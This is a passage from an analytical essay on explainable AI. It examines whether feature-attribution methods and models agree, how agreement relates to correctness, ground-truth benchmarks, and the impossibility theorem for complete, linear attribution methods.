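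This comparison is probably too easy. With its default settings, XGBoost trains on all the rows and columns, so changing the seed normally produces the same model, which is bound to agree with itself. The main study has better comparisons. XGBoost and LightGBM had an average correlation of 0.734, and the random forest had correlations of 0.59 to 0.61 with the other tree models. The tree models are therefore far from perfect agreement, although they still agree more with each other than with the regression.

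A further experiment added neural networks. The last column gives the share of pairs with a correlation below 0.5.

| Models compared | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
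| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other hardly more than models of different types did. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the paper's claim, and suggests that networks starting from different random values can settle on different solutions. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the type of model affects the explanation. Model type isn't the only cause of disagreement, though, and for neural networks it may not be the main one.

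The paper proposes a reliability score, the average correlation between several models' explanations for one case. To test it, Thackshanaramana computed the score from four models and checked whether a fifth agreed with them. The fifth agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. High scores can therefore help predict whether another model would have a similar explanation, but four of the five models were tree models, so the test is weaker evidence of agreement with other types.

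The paper recommends that institutions give an explanation when the reliability score is above 0.7 and warn of uncertainty when it is below 0.5. This would be a mistake if the explanation is meant to describe the model that made the decision. A lender's model might reject an applicant because of a rule that no other model has. The score would be low, but an explanation that named the rule would be correct, and the applicant would have particular reason to want it.

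### Explanations across many equally good models

A Rashomon set is a set of different models that perform about equally well on the same data. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Spieker and colleagues trained such sets on scenes from real driving videos. Each model had to link the car's action, such as slowing down or steering left, to the object that caused it. The features described the distance, movement and relative position of objects.

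The researchers used 100 boosted-tree models, which processed pairs of objects, and a set of graph neural networks, which processed all the objects in a scene together. They trained 116 graph neural networks and kept the 32 whose performance was within 5% of the best. They then ranked the features by SHAP score for each scene and measured how well the models agreed.

| Models | Predictions included | Average Kendall's W | Range over scenes |
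|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All | 0.32 | 0.08–0.61 |
| Boosted trees | Correct only | 0.40 | 0.24–0.61 |
| Graph networks | All | 0.07 | 0.02–0.24 |
| Graph networks | Correct only | 0.14 | 0.03–1.00 |

With 32 networks, a W of 0.07 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.04, so their rankings were almost unrelated. For the 100 tree models, the correlation was about 0.31. Some of this disagreement may arise because models that identify different objects as the cause are ranking the features of different objects. That could explain why agreement between the tree models rose when only correct predictions were counted.

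The rise in W for the networks, from 0.07 to 0.14, is harder to interpret because it may not reflect greater agreement. Removing the wrong predictions leaves fewer models, and W's chance level rises as the number of models falls. If ten networks were right about a scene, unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.10. If only one was right, W would be 1 by definition, which may explain the maximum of 1.00.

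Spieker and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappas of 0.6 to 0.9 for the most influential features and find this reassuring. But they may have used the free-marginal version of kappa, which is high for very short lists of features even when the models are unrelated. These values are therefore weak evidence of agreement.

They conclude that the ambiguity may belong to the problem itself. A car may stop because of both a pedestrian and a ball rolling into the road, and a good model could use either. They want people to ask what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why one model made it. That is a sensible question for an engineer who wants to know which parts of a scene can predict an action, but investigators of a crash would still need to know what the model in the car had responded to.

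The large difference between the two sets also suggests that the problem isn't the only source of ambiguity. The networks varied more in performance than the tree models, which were all within 2% of one another, so a stricter limit might have left a more uniform set of networks.

More training data can reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tried 17 types of model on five data sets and kept the three best configurations for each. They retrained these on samples that doubled repeatedly in size, starting at 16 cases. They then compared the models' SHAP scores by the overlap in top features and by a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to high-scoring features.

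The explanations varied widely when the models were trained on fewer than 128 cases and gradually converged as the samples grew. Ensembles of the selected models often agreed better than single models. Poiret and colleagues didn't correct their measures for chance, but the chance level for a given data set and list length doesn't depend on sample size, so it can't explain why agreement increased with larger samples.

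This is consistent with Thackshanaramana's finding. Models trained on small samples differ partly because each fits the noise in its own data. Larger samples reduce that noise, but they don't remove differences that come from what each type of model can represent. A linear model can't learn an interaction between two features, however many cases it is trained on, unless someone adds the interaction as a new feature.

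### Stability depends on the model, the method and the measure

People also compare a model's explanations before and after further training, and call the model stable if its explanations change little. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that calling a model stable in this sense is meaningful only for a particular attribution method.

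The researchers used three image networks, already trained on everyday photographs, to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They first trained only each network's final layer on X-rays, then fine-tuned the whole network. After each stage, they made attribution maps for the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

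They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both relatives of Grad-CAM. They measured stability mainly by intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index applied to the highlighted regions of the two maps. They also computed the Pearson correlation between the full maps.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
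| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by IoU, InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could therefore make InceptionV3 look better by reporting only the LayerCAM results. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test stability with at least two methods. They also want regulators to require medical device manufacturers to specify which method they use.

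ResNet50V2 came last under both methods, so the paper overstates the change when it calls it a complete reversal. Among the individual classes, the top two models swapped places only on pneumonia. Under both methods, DenseNet201 led on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 led on tuberculosis and lung opacity. The overall ranking changed mainly because InceptionV3's lead shrank on some classes and it fell further behind on others.

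The choice of measure had a larger effect than the choice of method. ResNet50V2 was the least stable network by IoU but the most stable by correlation, under both methods. IoU isn't corrected for chance, and it rises with the size of the highlighted regions. Two unrelated maps that each highlight 87.5% of an image would have an IoU of about 0.78, close to InceptionV3's best result. InceptionV3 had the highest IoU under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation, as we would expect if its maps highlighted large areas.

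Stable maps aren't necessarily a good sign either. Fine-tuning changed every layer of these networks, so an accurate explanation might have to change too. InceptionV3 improved most between the two stages, with its F1 score rising from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Yet InceptionV3's maps had the highest IoU under LayerCAM. Perhaps the network changed little on the images it had already classified correctly, or perhaps LayerCAM's maps didn't reflect the change. The researchers could test this by covering the highlighted regions at both stages and checking whether the network's output changes in the same way.

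## Whether agreement makes an explanation more likely to be correct

Advocates and critics of judging explanations by agreement differ mainly over how much more likely an explanation is to be right when two methods give it than when it comes from either method alone.

Suppose a model has five features and one of them matters most for a given prediction. Two methods each name that feature with probability 0.7, and a method that is wrong is equally likely to name any of the other four. If their errors are independent, both methods are right for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of predictions. They name the same wrong feature for 0.3 × 0.3 × ¼ = 2.25%. The probability that they are right when they agree is therefore

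0.49 / (0.49 + 0.0225) = 0.96

If the second method always copies the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.70. The table also includes cases where the second method copies the first for some predictions and is independent for the rest.

| How often method 2 copies method 1 | How often they agree | Probability that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51% | 0.96 |
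| A quarter of the time | 63% | 0.86 |
| Half the time | 76% | 0.79 |
| Three quarters of the time | 88% | 0.74 |
| Always | 100% | 0.70 |

Two real methods that share part of their calculation can produce the same error for the same reason, which has the same effect as if one had copied the other.

We can't tell from the rate of agreement alone how often two methods are right when they agree. Two methods that agree on 76% of predictions could be 70% accurate with half their answers copied, and then they are right 79% of the time when they agree. They could also be 87% accurate with independent errors, which raises that figure to 99%. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how accurate the methods are, and for a black box we usually don't.

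Errors can also coincide without any copying. If both methods tend to pick the same wrong feature, such as a column with large values, even independent errors will fall on that feature, and the feature they agree on is correct only 84% of the time. On predictions where each method has just a 10% chance of being right, the two are more likely to agree on a wrong feature than on the right one, and agreement lowers the probability that they are right from 0.10 to 0.05.

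All these figures depend on the assumption that one feature is the correct answer. In the three-feature model, occlusion and Shapley values put different features first and neither is wrong, so there is no single correct answer until someone defines "matters most". Agreement between methods with different targets can still be useful. If a factor ranks first both by its share of the score and by the effect of correcting it alone, a lender can name it as the main reason without knowing which of the two the applicant wanted. But this conclusion is about two quantities, and both have to be correct.

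### Which errors are independent

Random sampling is the clearest source of independent errors. In the three-feature model, a Shapley value estimate from 10 random orders correctly ranks x₃ first in 66% of runs. When two runs with different random orders agree on the top feature, they are right 88% of the time, but they agree in only 49% of cases. A single run with 20 orders takes the same computing time as the two shorter runs and is right in 88% of all cases, so using more samples is better than checking whether runs agree.

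Errors that come from a method's design don't vary from run to run, and several methods can share them.

| What the methods share | Methods | What they can all get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The slope of the output close to the input | Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad with little noise | They give a low score to a feature whose effect has levelled off |
| A baseline | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values, occlusion | They give 0 to a feature that already has its baseline value |
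| Inputs with some features switched off | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | They depend on how the model treats inputs unlike its training data |

For example, suppose an applicant's utilization equals the value in the lender's reference profile. All four methods in the second row give it a score of 0. That is correct as a comparison with the profile, but the applicant might conclude that reducing her utilization wouldn't help. All four methods could agree on the score even if doing so would help a great deal.

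Some methods are more closely related than the table shows. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley calculation that keeps only one term, the effect of adding a feature when all the others are present. They also cite a proof that DeepLIFT's standard rule and Integrated Gradients give the same scores in the limit of small changes to the input. The proof covers only networks with a simple structure and doesn't automatically extend to transformers.

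The tests by Neely and colleagues are consistent with this, since methods with a shared implementation agreed most. Averaged over the five data sets, Kendall's tau on DistilBERT was 0.50 within the two related pairs (Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP) and 0.11 for the other pairs of attribution methods. On the BiLSTM, the corresponding values were 0.77 and 0.43. The researchers used the same baseline, a padding token, for every method that needed one, so a shared baseline was not enough to produce much agreement on DistilBERT.

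Some of the agreement within families probably comes from shared errors rather than accuracy. On DistilBERT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP hardly agreed even though they approximate the same values, so their families can't both be accurate. Yet each of the two methods agreed moderately well with its closest relative.

Nobody can read a probability off these correlations, though, because they don't show how often any of the methods was right.

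### Tests with known answers

To measure how often explanations that agree are correct, researchers need predictions whose correct explanations they already know. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), "correct" can mean that an explanation describes the process that generated the data, or that it describes which features influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong relationship.

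An attribution can be right about which columns a model uses but wrong about which columns are associated with the outcome. Suppose a model predicts loan default from a table that contains each applicant's reported income, which includes a reporting error, and a second column that records only the error. The error alone doesn't help predict default, but a good model can subtract it from reported income to recover the true figure. Most attribution methods would therefore give the error column a score other than 0. A benchmark could count their agreement as a success if its reference answers list the columns the model uses, or as a failure if they list the columns associated with default.

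Many benchmarks use synthetic data. Researchers write a rule that determines the outcome from certain features, train a model on the resulting data, and check whether attribution methods pick out those features. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes the underlying assumption that, because a complex model is too hard to read, the rule that generated the data can supply the correct answer instead.

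*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on data labelled by a known rule may not use the features in that rule. If the rule uses monthly income but the network has learned to use annual income, two accurate attribution methods would both identify annual income, and a benchmark based on the rule would count this as agreement on a wrong answer.

One solution is to generate data that forces any accurate model to follow the known explanations. *OpenXAI* (2022) says its data guarantees this because the features are independent of one another and the cases fall into clearly separated groups, each with its own set of important features. Independence rules out the problem with the two income columns, but it also removes one of the main reasons methods disagree, so the results may not apply to a real loan table.

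OpenXAI scores six attribution methods with the measures from the disagreement study, such as feature agreement and rank agreement. It compares each explanation with the known answer, whereas the original study compared one method with another. A feature agreement of 0.8 with the known answer means that 80% of the top features are right. Two methods could have the same feature agreement with each other even if all the features they share were wrong.

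Another solution keeps the correlations between features and computes the true Shapley values exactly. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) draws its data from known distributions, so it can calculate how the unknown features depend on any set of known ones and measure how far a method's scores are from the true values. The paper suggests using this to find methods that deteriorate when features are highly correlated. The benchmark still assumes that Shapley values are what the user wants.

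Researchers can also start from the model. *AttributionLab* builds neural networks by hand, so the designers know which inputs each network uses. The 2026 framework works out the correct scores by intervening on synthetic inputs, where it can remove a feature without the artefacts that masking leaves in a photograph. Simple readable models are a third option, but even these don't always provide a single answer. Han and colleagues disagree with Koenen and Wright about the right scores for a linear model.

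A planted feature is a compromise that works with ordinary networks. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers:

1. Insert a word into the training texts so that it gives away the correct class.
2. Train the classifier and confirm that it relies on the word.
3. Check whether each attribution method ranks the word near the top.

Step 2 avoids the main weakness of synthetic data because it tests what the classifier has learned. But the protocol provides a correct answer only for the planted word, and a strong shortcut may be easier to find than the mixture of weak clues behind most predictions. Two methods that both find the planted word may still be wrong when they agree about an ordinary text.

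Some benchmarks meant to provide known answers still rely on a form of agreement. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic flight data to test SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts take-off delays. Their reference scores come from their own method, AddCBR, which multiplies each feature's value by a weight from the model and rescales the products to add up to the prediction.

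This is easy to understand, but it gives each feature the same weight for every flight. In the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), x₁ has no effect on the output because x₂ is off, yet AddCBR would give x₁ a share of the prediction whenever x₁'s weight is above zero. A method that correctly gave x₁ a score of 0 would score worse for disagreeing with AddCBR. Islam and colleagues tested their reference by deleting features and observing the model's predictions, which supports it better than agreement with SHAP would. They also cite a review by Mainali and Weber, which found that 81% of works describing machine-learning applications as explainable don't evaluate the quality of their explanations.

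These benchmarks are designed to measure how close each method comes to a known answer, but no well-known study seems to test directly whether methods are right more often when they agree. The closest evidence is Ma and Wang's EEG study, where the methods in the majority did better on a masking test, but that test has no known answer to compare them against.

Researchers could probably fill much of this gap with results they already have. A benchmark like OpenXAI runs six methods on the same predictions, which gives 15 pairs to compare. For each pair, they would only need to count how often the two methods agree and how often they are right when they do.

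### Methods that agree and are no better than guessing

For some questions, agreement between certain methods can give no evidence that either is correct, even if both calculations are exact. This follows from a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method scores each function separately.

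The theorem concerns what people can infer from the scores about how the model behaves near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues consider several such tasks. A user may want to know whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly, an auditor whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and a refused applicant which change would get her accepted, a task known as algorithmic recourse.

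Three models with a single feature show why the scores may not help. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B: rises to 1.6 at x = 0.8, then falls | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C: rises to 1 at x = 0.8, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in all three models, because completeness requires the score to equal the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A, lowers the output of model B and has no effect on model C.

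Suppose an applicant sees the score and has to decide whether a small increase would raise the output. Any rule based only on the score must treat models A and B alike. If the rule answers "yes" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. In medical testing terms, the rule's worst-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity across models can't add up to more than 1.

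The same construction works with many features. We can give each feature its own function, choose that function's values at the input and the baseline to produce any score, and then make the function rise, fall or stay flat near the input. So for any list of scores, models that behave in opposite ways near the input can receive exactly those scores from every complete and linear method with the same baseline.

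The theorem depends on several conditions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that bend like model B, which neural networks easily satisfy. The function also needs room to bend between the baseline and the region the user is asking about. And the user must have only the scores to go on. If any of these fails, the scores can be informative:

- If the applicant knows that the model is linear, models B and C are ruled out, and a score of 1 means that an increase of 0.1 in x adds 0.1 to the output.
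- If she wants to know what would happen if x returned to its baseline value, the score gives the exact answer for all three models.
- If she can run the model at 1.1, she can read the answer off the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the last option. They argue that once someone has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods. They also tested five attribution methods against answers obtained this way, but didn't report how much the methods agreed with one another.

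The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At x = 1, the gradients of the three models are 1, −3 and 0, which correctly show the effect of a very small change but not how far that effect continues. LIME and SmoothGrad aren't complete in general either, but a method isn't reliable just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem is also about the worst case. In ordinary trained networks, a feature with a high score may often have a strong effect near the input being explained, in which case SHAP would do better than guessing. The theorem shows only that completeness and linearity don't guarantee this, so someone has to check it for the kind of model in question.

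SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on the models in the proof, both giving the feature a score of 1 in models A, B and C. An applicant who saw one score and then the other would feel more confident about raising x, but she would learn nothing new from the second score about whether raising it would help. This is the bottom row of the first table, where one method always copies the other.

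Later accounts of the theorem don't always make this clear. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem isn't about disagreement, and the methods it covers agree on the models in its proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem offers no clear suggestions for what to do instead, which overlooks the advice to define a task and run the model.

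*Sum-of-Parts* has its own impossibility result, which holds for much simpler functions. It shows that scores for individual features can't represent a function in which a single group of features works together, but scores for groups can. In the three-feature model, grouping x₁ and x₂ also removes the disagreement, since occlusion and Shapley values both give 3 to the group and 2 to x₃. A user who needs to know how x₁ and x₂ matter separately would still have to choose between the two methods.

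Models can also be built to mislead popular explanation methods, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) warns that people can manipulate explanation tools to produce the explanations they want. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence when the model's supplier benefits from a particular explanation, as a lender might.

### A study that would settle the question

Neely and colleagues proposed part of the necessary study as future work. They wanted to create toy data with a single correct ranking for each case and see whether explanation methods could recover it. Testing the value of agreement would take a few more steps:

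1. Choose the question before running any method, for example "Which feature would change the output most if it returned to its baseline value?"
2. Build a varied set of models whose answers are known. Some should be networks built by hand, and others should be trained networks whose answers the researchers have found by running them on every relevant change. The set should include interactions, correlated features and effects that level off.
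3. Apply methods from the same family and from different families, all with the same output, features and baseline, and with enough samples to make random error negligible.
4. For each pair of methods, compare how often they are right when they agree with how often each is right overall.
5. Among the predictions that both methods get wrong, count how often they name the same wrong feature, and compare this with the rate expected from independent errors.
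6. Repeat the comparison on types of model that played no part in the earlier steps.

Step 4 would show directly how likely an explanation is to be correct when methods agree, and whether that probability is closer to 0.96 or 0.70. Step 5 would help explain why. The researchers should also compare agreement with the best single method. If that method is right 90% of the time, and explanations that two weaker methods agree on are right 85% of the time, users would do better to rely on the best method alone.

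The study wouldn't need a huge number of predictions. If two methods agree on 100 predictions and are right about 79 of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is enough to rule out a true accuracy of 96%. But the study would need many different models, because a hundred predictions from one network may all share the same peculiarity.

The choice of question in step 1 could change the result. Integrated Gradients and SHAP might be right nearly every time they agree about a return to the baseline, but no better than chance when they agree about a small change near the input. The study should therefore report a separate figure for each question. A lender could then use the figure for the question its applicants are asking, if its model resembles those in the study.
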